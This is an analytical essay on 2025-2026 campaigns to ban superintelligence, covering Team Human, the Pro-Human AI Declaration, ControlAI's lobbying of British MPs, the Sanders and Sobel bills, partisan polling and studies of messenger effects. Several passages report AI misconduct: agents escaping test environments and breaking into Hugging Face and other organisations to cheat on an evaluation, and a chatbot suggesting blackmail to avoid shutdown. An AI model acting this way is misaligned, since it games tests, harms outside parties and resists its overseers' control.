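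Disclosure became more important as the campaigns grew. On 3 October 2026, a group of creators launched Team Human with support from the Center for AI Safety. Its founders are Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI risk. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports that, according to the campaign, nobody was paid to join, but the centre separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators must label as sponsored.

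A label lets viewers discount what they hear, but it doesn't show whether an unpaid creator hopes for a sponsorship later. The campaign's opponents also have financial interests. Political committees campaign against regulation with backing from Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money on both sides had polarised the subject and diverted attention from civil rights.

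Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* advertises creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers. Diario TI pointed out that this figure counts many people more than once, because they subscribe to several channels, and that subscribers have not signed anything. The campaign asks for a global slowdown through international agreements and is more specific than the 2025 statement about how to get one. Governments would track specialised AI chips as they track nuclear material, and an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would check compliance.

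The creators disagree about why to slow down AI as much as the celebrities of 2025 disagreed about why to ban superintelligence. The maker of Joseph's Machines, a channel about elaborate contraptions, signed because in July 2026 hundreds of AI models escaped a test environment and attacked a real company to cheat on their evaluation. This documented loss of control is a more concrete reason than Hawking or Kissinger could have given. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos to fight misinformation.

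Popular video also affects how AI risk is framed. Spartz made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown, and at first few people watched it. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He now prefers stories about AI takeovers, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". The blackmail illustrated the alignment problem better, because it showed a system using unwelcome means to keep itself running. Viewers drawn by the new title may have learned this too, but they may also have come away imagining a malevolent machine, an image Musk had suggested in 2014 when he likened AI to a demon.

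### A longer list of worries

The Future of Life Institute next tried to turn its list of names into an alliance of organisations. In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else would be there, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). They agreed on 33 principles, which the Future of Life Institute released on 4 March as the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

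*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America among the supporters of a later declaration. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Bengio and Russell, who had signed the 2025 statement, signed this one too. The organisers deliberately left out representatives of the AI industry this time, according to *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026), the Turkish version of an Independent article.

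The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the previous October's proposed ban on superintelligence, with the same two conditions, as one of its 33 principles. Other principles cover monopolies, chatbots that form emotional attachments with children, labels for AI-generated content, privacy and criminal penalties for executives. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people as creators, caregivers, companions and workers, but the declaration does not use the word "extinction".

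Each group of supporters could find its own concern in the text. Teachers' unions care about children's development, actors about machines that imitate them, and churches about families. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accused Silicon Valley of "a transhumanist project". That is an odd accusation from an ally of a field whose early work was closely tied to transhumanism, and it suggests that the field's new allies know little about that past or don't much mind it.

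The most telling new supporter is Meredith Whittaker of Signal, who in 2023 had dismissed talk of extinction as a "ghost story". She signed a document that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, most likely because it also calls for the things she cares about. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, signed as well. Signatories only had to "agree with the spirit" of the principles, so neither necessarily accepts the argument for existential risk. But the objection that existential risk distracts from other harms is much weaker when a single campaign addresses both, and Whittaker, one of the objection's best-known proponents, apparently found the combination acceptable.

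The declaration's longer list still includes the problem of control, which it treats more precisely than the 2025 statement does. The declaration calls for an off-switch in every powerful system and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without supervision or resist shutdown. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's six premises would welcome all of this, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a system more capable than its makers won't resist shutdown.

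The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) found public support for these measures too, though the institute chose questions that favoured this result. The survey asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. One promised to protect children, relationships and privacy and to hold companies accountable, while the other would avoid heavy rules and leave matters to engineers and markets. Of those surveyed, 80% preferred the first and 10% the second.

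When asked about single principles, 83% agreed that people must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and 69% agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions hold. Only 9% disagreed with the prohibition, but it won less agreement than any other principle for which the institute gave a figure. The gaps between the least popular principles are within the poll's 4.7-point margin of error, so their order may mean nothing, but the 14-point gap between the prohibition and the off-switch is too large to dismiss as error. The field can evidently recruit allies more easily for control over existing AI than for a ban on something that doesn't exist yet.

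The institute's advertising follows the same reasoning. In February 2026 it began a campaign of up to $8 million called Protect What's Human. According to Combs, the narrator of one 60-second advertisement asks whether the next generation will grow up with real friends, teachers and first dates, and adds that machines cannot raise children. Another includes the line "our hands built America". These lines are effective at making a parent or a builder think about AI, but neither would learn from them that AI researchers fear losing control of their systems.

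The new framing has already helped the institute gain access to at least one state government. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from AI. According to Hardin's page, the result was a training course for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm, both meant to address dangerous companion chatbots. Neither would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, but the officials who run them now have a reason to talk to the institute.

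## Elected politicians and party loyalty, 2025–2026

In 2026, members of the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Unlike other endorsers, such as Prince Harry, politicians can vote on the law. But they also belong to parties, and people take cues from politicians when forming their own views, so their support may repel as many people as it attracts. In Britain, campaigners recruited politicians from most parties before the public was paying much attention. In the United States, the best-known bill came from the left, and the president opposed its aims.

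### How ControlAI recruits British politicians

ControlAI, a non-profit, began approaching British politicians at the end of 2024. Its staff write to politicians they have never met, brief those who agree to a meeting, ask them to sign a short statement, and then encourage them to speak publicly and act in Parliament. About three people did this full time. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that they had collected 125 signatures by 5 May 2026 and held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they came to a meeting, 48.5% signed. That is a high rate for a request from strangers about human extinction, though politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation.

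The wording of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* makes it easy to sign. The statement begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, a reference to the 2023 extinction statement. Because this opening reports other people's views, a politician can sign without claiming any knowledge of AI. Signatories do assert that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask Britain to keep "its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

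Labour made that promise in its election manifesto, as a Labour politician recalled in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour MP can therefore sign out of loyalty to the manifesto, and a Conservative to embarrass the government for ignoring it, without supporting a ban on superintelligence, although the article supports one.

ControlAI names its supporters without giving their parties. Of the 44 MPs on its list, 25 won their seats in 2024 for Labour, five for the Scottish National Party, four for Plaid Cymru, four for the Greens, three for the Conservatives, and one each for the Liberal Democrats, the Social Democratic and Labour Party and the Alliance Party. None was elected for Reform UK. "Cross-party" is accurate, but support in the House of Commons comes overwhelmingly from the left and from Scottish and Welsh nationalists.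 Conservative supporters are more prominent in the House of Lords, where they include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister. Another 32 signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

lgonza considers this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history, after comparing it with eight others. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate bill, needed about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. But the People's Pledge, which demanded a referendum on membership of the European Union, recruited 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI had after sixteen months. ControlAI's total looks better because it includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures. In its defence, the People's Pledge had sympathetic newspapers and a public that already wanted a referendum,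 while few MPs in 2024 had heard of superintelligence. lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI and openly declares the conflict of interest.

The campaign mostly reached politicians without government posts. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

### From signatures to a bill

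The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence and extinction since the campaign began. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The government has since rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

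Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. The bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence, restrict the "precursors" needed to build it, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. It defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. This comes closer to the field's worry about losing control than a definition based on test scores would. But a regulator might not discover such a capability until somebody had built the system, which is presumably why the bill also covers precursors.

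Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel telling MPs that nobody knows how to control superintelligent AI and that it would resist being shut down. He then urged them to "take back control", the slogan of the Brexit campaign, which may have been an appeal to the right. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and this one had no government support. Its next debate was due on 13 November.

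The signatories rely almost entirely on the authority of others. Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, argued for a moratorium in February 2026. His *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the director general of the security service MI5, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledge an existential threat. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that she wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat. She also wanted significant investment in British AI, because the country depended on American and Chinese models. Like Rishi Sunak in 2023, she saw no contradiction between fearing the most advanced AI and wanting a larger AI industry in Britain.

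In December 2025 the government answered the campaign by saying that existing regulators already covered AI, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. But on 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He promised to make human control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, and to seek a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

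Burnham sounded much like a ControlAI signatory, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he relied on an assessment by specialists at the government's AI Security Institute, and he added that the institute was not certain. Sunak had founded the institute after hearing from AI developers. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May, probably under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, and its campaign may have made it politically safer for Burnham to speak.

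### Sanders's bill and Trump's refusal

Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sponsored the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the bill to 3 September, while the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that they unveiled it on 23 September. They probably announced the plan first and published the bill later.

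Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the celebrities of 2025 had asked for a prohibition that scientists and the public could lift. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

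The definition of superintelligence is a weakness of Sanders and Casar's bill. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* includes only systems that exceed humans across most domains. The 2025 statement also came with two definitions, but vagueness matters less in a petition, which cannot send anyone to prison. Under the bill's broader wording, prosecutors might be able to bring charges over systems that fall short of superintelligence.

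Sanders relied on other people's expertise, much as the British did, saying that "scientists have been clear" that AI is an existential threat. Casar spoke of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI", which covers misuse and the alignment problem. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said in a personal capacity that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

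Sanders also blamed "oligarchs" at technology companies. After the November elections, according to Common Dreams, he asked "the new Democratic majority" in a single sentence to stop the oligarchs' greed, halt data centre construction and ban superintelligence. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, said that a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence had to be Congress's top priority and could not wait until 2027. Neither made much effort to attract Republicans. A conservative who fears superintelligence but likes data centres and dislikes Sanders has two reasons to stay away from his version of the cause. ControlAI avoids this problem in its statement by praising AI's use in science and medicine and criticising nobody by name.

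Some Republicans shared the concern. Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Steve Bannon had signed the 2025 statement. The AI Kill Switch Act had sponsors from both parties, and in early September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. These proposals are much weaker than a ban, which may be why members of both parties supported them.

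Trump refused to slow AI down because he thought China would gain an advantage. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company had called for a slower pace, so he was opposing executives whom critics accuse of using fear to win favourable rules. At the end of the month he and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord under which, in his words, the companies would "self-police". He could present this as a response to public worry without accepting any limit on development. Alvanetta Alexander, a Georgia Democrat and informatics nurse, said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) that companies asked to regulate themselves "regulate toward their own interest".

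### Has the fear of catastrophe become partisan?

In a YouGov poll from August 2023, similar shares of Democrats (75%) and Republicans (78%) said AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023). Fewer people worry that it will. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. In 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The 17-point gap opened because liberals became more worried, while conservatives' level of concern barely changed.

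One commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online post about an earlier YouGov survey, thought the pollster's wording probably biased the answers. If it did, the levels of concern are unreliable. But if the wording stayed the same, it is less likely to explain the change in concern, because a loaded question should affect both groups in both years.

The divide began before the events of summer 2026. By March, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Pew Research Center asked a milder question in June 2025, whether people were more worried than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, and found the parties level. Republicans had been more worried than Democrats since 2021,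 but their own concern had fallen by nine points since 2023 while Democrats' concern grew.

This is roughly what elite cues would produce after Trump returned to office as a champion of AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (February 2026) also fits this explanation, since it found that Democrats had become the party with less confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. They may simply distrust whatever this government does. No pollster has tested the elite-cue explanation directly, and Democrats could also have grown more worried about AI because they read different news or work in different jobs.

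In the autumn polls, the left was more worried about AI than the right. Between 13 and 15 September, Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Among both Trump's voters and his opponent's, 17% thought it almost certain. *Poll* (2026), in the conservative outlet The Blaze, emphasised how closely the two sides agreed. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

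The parties are closer on what the government should do. In the same October poll, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was not doing enough to regulate AI. In Georgia, 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves. Most people in both parties also think it is highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The parties differ more over slowing AI development. Public First found that 58% of left-leaning voters and 44% of right-leaning voters favoured a pause, while 40% of right-leaning voters wanted development to continue.

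Voters in the two parties therefore now differ in how concerned they are about catastrophe, but they are not on opposite sides. Most Republicans want more regulation than their president does. But when asked about Trump by name, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approve of how he handles AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Those figures may reflect loyalty to Trump more than any view of AI.

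The divide could still widen, because Democrats now stand to gain from the issue. In April voters trusted the parties about equally on AI, but by October Democrats led by 26% to 19%, with about half of Americans trusting neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported this advantage in September. A candidate who campaigns on AI risk to beat Republicans will probably make some Republican voters doubt that risk.

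### What "doomer" does to an argument

A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to bring catastrophe. The word describes a temperament more than a claim, so opponents can use it to make a warning sound like gloominess. Listeners are then less likely to ask why someone thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction. The label also groups Geoffrey Hinton, who considers 10% a reasonable estimate, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who regards disaster as nearly certain. Some people in the field call themselves doomers as a joke, which makes it harder to object when opponents use the word seriously.

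Those who use it argue that people who dwell on catastrophe forget the harm delay would do. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, because the technology could prevent deaths. If AI would produce a cancer treatment in 2030, a two-year pause would mean two more years of deaths. They also fear that China would not pause, and some blame alarming rhetoric for the attack on Sam Altman's home.

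Delay has real drawbacks, and supporters of a ban should say how large a risk would justify them. But whether delay is justified depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and the label lets people avoid that question. Trump calls the warnings a "hoax", which is a stronger accusation because it implies that the people giving them are lying. Jacob Coxon tried to rule that out in his resignation thread by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt."

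Some people on the left also dismiss superintelligence. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote that there was no risk of it coming and that the danger was the "technofascists" who control the software. Progressives who agree with her have a reason to oppose Trump's AI policy and still reject Sanders's argument for a ban.

### Politicians, escaped agents and insiders

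Security incidents, as well as politicians, may have drawn attention to AI risk in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), those models seem to have reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, not because they tried to escape. Meta reported a similar case.

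The other rival cause is Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His warning persuaded people partly because colleagues who could still lose their jobs confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His reply had 40.2 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected the posts two days later. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of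 control very soon. Coxon was on CNN the next evening, and Hinton was on the BBC.

ControlAI had its 125 signatures two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so that incident cannot explain the British politicians' support. Sanders announced his bill five days before Coxon resigned, and his office justified it by citing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sobel introduced his on the day of the thread, so he must have started drafting it earlier. Both bills to ban superintelligence were therefore already under way by then, although Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, credits Coxon with waking up lawmakers "the world over".

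Coxon's thread better explains the political response that followed. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote an open letter asking the United Nations to intervene in the unsafe development of superintelligence, and argued that governments must step in whether or not the warnings were genuine. In the United States, several possible presidential candidates rushed out plans for AI within weeks. The summer's incidents probably also drew more attention to the thread, since readers had just seen AI agents do something their makers did not want. The incidents had not drawn enough attention on their own. Berger complained in July that she had to scroll a long way down the news to find the attack on Hugging Face.

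The politicians cited events and experts more often than the insiders cited politicians. Sanders cited the incidents and later Hinton, Berger cited the companies and the attack, and Burnham cited a government institute, while Coxon and the colleagues who supported him wrote about their own work and their employers. The politicians' statements resulted from attention to the issue more than they caused it, but they gave the insiders something specific to support, such as the bill Scholz endorsed.

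Even so, the public worried more about people misusing AI than about the alignment problem. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) poll at the end of September, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own.

After the midterm elections, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems, and Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn the public before Congress regulated the industry. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to do so. He thought it was long past time to stop taking cues from the AI industry and let democratic governments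 set the agenda.

Fithian's advice is easier to follow in a country where politicians can consult their own experts. Burnham could quote a British public institute that tests the most advanced models. The American equivalent has about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's budget. Members of Congress who want to know how dangerous a new system is still depend largely on the people who build it.

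## What experiments show about the messenger

A simple experiment could settle much of the disagreement about Hawking, Kissinger and Prince Harry. Researchers would show thousands of people the same short warning about AI catastrophe, attributed at random to a computer scientist, a chief executive, a senator, an actor or a bishop. Any difference in opinion too large to be luck would come from the name. Hovland and Weiss ran this kind of experiment on atomic submarines in 1951. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for AI catastrophe with such a range of speakers, so nobody knows how much a celebrity's or a bishop's warning changes minds, or whether it affects Democrats and Republicans differently.

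### Experiments that changed the speaker

The closest experiment concerned AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 American adults into five groups. Two groups read that AI saves energy, and two read that it consumes enormous amounts. In each pair, one group received the message from a scientist and the other from a news outlet. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from -100 to 100.

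The content of the message strongly affected how people rated AI, but the speaker made almost no difference. Compared with people who read nothing, those who read the positive message rated AI about 20 points higher, and those who read the negative one rated it about 29 points lower. The positive message raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news, while the negative message lowered them by 28.4 and 30.4 points. The speaker affected only one of many outcomes, people's interest in buying an AI-enabled fridge. Researchers who test many outcomes should expect one or two such results by chance.

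This is weak evidence that speakers don't matter in general. The news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups were ultimately relying on scientists. An actor or a senator would have contrasted much more sharply with a scientist. Readers also had little reason to suspect that either speaker had something to gain. Brodeur and colleagues mention an earlier study of home heating that compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. There, too, the content made a substantial difference and the messenger did not. But people may rely more on the speaker when they can't judge a claim from their own experience, and few people can judge a claim about superintelligence that way.

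Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes an experiment with a wider range of speakers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an imitation post about an AI risk on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post appeared to come from scientists, a government, AI companies, the traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. Zhang measured participants' trust in AI and in science before and after they saw the post, and also how credible they found it and how much they feared AI. The data description reports no results, and the experiment did not include clergy or entertainers.

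In a third experiment, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), researchers randomly gave each AI expert one of four texts. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that did not mention existential risk. Each man wrote his own warning, so if Russell's persuaded more experts than Joy's, it could be because the experts respect Russell or because he made a better argument. The researchers could have separated these two effects by putting Joy's name on Russell's text for half its readers, as long as they told everyone the truth afterwards.

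*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American adults on how credible, careful and unbiased they considered different kinds of scientist. AI scientists were rated lower than climate scientists and scientists in general, mainly because people doubted their prudence. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Dror Walter spoke of public unease about unintended consequences. However, opinions of AI scientists depended less on politics than those of climate scientists. An AI researcher might therefore start with less public trust than a climatologist but lose less of it on one side of politics. Still, people who consider AI scientists careless might be more inclined to believe one who says the profession is careless, and a survey about groups of scientists can't test that.

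Campaigners have done little to fill the gap. In *Messages, frames and messengers*, a communications specialist with experience of climate campaigns looked for an organisation that trains trusted people from outside AI, such as doctors and clergy, to talk to sceptical adults about AI safety, and found none. Climate Outreach, a British charity, trains people to do this for climate change, after studying whom each part of the public trusts.

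### How many people a messenger study needs

A good messenger experiment would have to be large. Suppose 50% of people who hear a warning from a scientist agree that AI risk should be a priority, and 53% of those who hear it from an actor do. Three points may sound trivial, but among American adults it would be about 8 million people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist, researchers need this many people in each group:

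n = 2 × (0.5 × 0.5) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 4,350

The first part of the formula, 0.5 × 0.5, measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person, and the 2 is there because both groups vary. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The 0.03 is the three-point difference, and because it is squared, finding a difference half as large takes four times as many people.

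Two speakers therefore require about 8,700 people, and six require about 26,000. In the energy experiment, roughly 860 people heard from a scientist and 860 from the news. With groups of that size, a yes-or-no question would reliably reveal a difference of about seven points but could easily miss a difference of three. Zhang had about 106 people for each source, enough to detect a difference of about 19 points. If Zhang finds two sources equally persuasive, that rules out only a very large difference between them.

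Nobody seems to have used a sample of more than 10,000 people to find out who should deliver the warning, although two studies of other questions about AI had samples that large. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on existential risk headlines had 10,800 participants. Either sample would have been large enough to compare two speakers, though not within each country separately.

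### Celebrities and party leaders outside AI

Researchers have measured the effects of a few endorsements on other subjects well. In 2007 Oprah Winfrey, then the most popular talk-show host in the United States, endorsed Barack Obama for the Democratic presidential nomination. The economists Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore estimated her influence in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?* (2013). They could not control which voters heard from Winfrey, so they used sales of her magazine and of the books she recommended to estimate where she was most popular. Obama did better in those places than other facts about them would predict. Winfrey's popularity there did not predict how people had voted in earlier elections, which makes it less likely that her fans lived where voters already favoured candidates like him.

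Garthwaite and Moore estimated that Oprah Winfrey's endorsement brought Obama about a million extra votes, with a plausible range of about 420,000 to 1.6 million. He received more than 17 million in the primaries, so even a very famous and well-liked person persuaded only a small share of voters, though the extra votes were still valuable in a close race.

The conditions for Winfrey's endorsement were unusually favourable. Her fans already trusted her, they only had to choose one Democrat over another, and they could act on her advice by voting. Someone who hears Prince Harry call for a ban on superintelligence has to accept an unfamiliar argument and then has no obvious way to act on it. Most Democratic primary voters also shared Winfrey's politics, so her endorsement was unlikely to put many of them off.

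The political scientist Stephen Nicholson tested that danger in *Polarizing Cues* (2012). In survey experiments around the 2008 presidential election, he told some people that Obama or his Republican opponent, John McCain, supported a policy. A leader's support did not persuade his own party's voters, but it turned the other party's voters against the policy. George W. Bush's support likewise left Republicans unmoved and drove Democrats away. If this applies to AI, Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence could reduce Republican support for the cause without winning over many Democrats. The Future of Life Institute tried to avoid the problem in 2025 by recruiting supporters from both parties, but no experiment has tested whether Steve Bannon's name on such a list reassures Republicans or Susan Rice's puts them off.

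Researchers who ignored party could miss the effect completely. Suppose a warning from Sanders raises support by five points among Democrats and lowers it by five among Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the average change is zero, although the warning has opened a ten-point gap between the parties. To detect that gap, a study would need about 3,100 people, or about 785 in each of four groups: Democrats and Republicans who hear from Sanders, and Democrats and Republicans who hear the same words from someone neutral. Detecting a three-point difference between speakers takes far more people than that, and detecting a three-point gap between the parties would take nearly 35,000.

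Angelina Jolie's disclosure about her health shows how a warning can reach the wrong people. In May 2013 the actor wrote in the New York Times that she carried a BRCA1 mutation, which can greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, and that surgeons had removed both her breasts to prevent the disease. Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena examined insurance records for more than nine million American women for *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, published in the BMJ in 2016. Doctors ordered 0.71 BRCA tests a day per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before Jolie's article and 1.13 in the 15 working days after it, an increase of about 59%. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2012, so the season can't explain it.

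Mastectomies did not become more common over the following months. Among women who had the test, the share who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, which suggests that many of the additional women tested were at low risk. Jolie's disclosure had two advantages over a typical celebrity's warning about AI, because she had faced the decision herself and her readers could ask a doctor for a specific test. It drew a great deal of attention, but much of that apparently came from people at low risk.

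### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares spoke at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

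The increase was smaller than the jump in the median suggests. People chose among seven ranges, so "50%" means 40% to 60%, and "70%" means 60% to 80%. Kestin and Soares had both sets of answers from 89 people. The median is the answer of the 45th person when all 89 are ranked from least to most worried, so it can jump by 20 points if only a few people in the middle move to the next range. Most of the audience (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down. The mean, which summarizes the change better, rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

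The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 42 of the 89 said they had already heard a great deal about the subject or were experts in it. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Their median estimate of 50% was ten times the median AI researchers gave on a similar question in 2023. The results therefore can't show how Soares would affect people who think the idea is absurd, because most of them presumably didn't attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they were unimpressed.

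The event also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice without hearing the talk. Suppose Kestin had sent a random half of the audience to a lecture on black holes instead, and their average estimate of AI risk had still risen by two points, perhaps because the first survey had made them think about it. Only about four of the six points would then be due to Soares. Little else can have changed in an hour, so the event probably caused most of the rise in the answers, but it is harder to know whether it changed beliefs. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel they ought to give one, even anonymously. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later to see whether the change had lasted. In Hovland and Weiss's experiment, the difference in effect between credible and less credible sources had faded within weeks.

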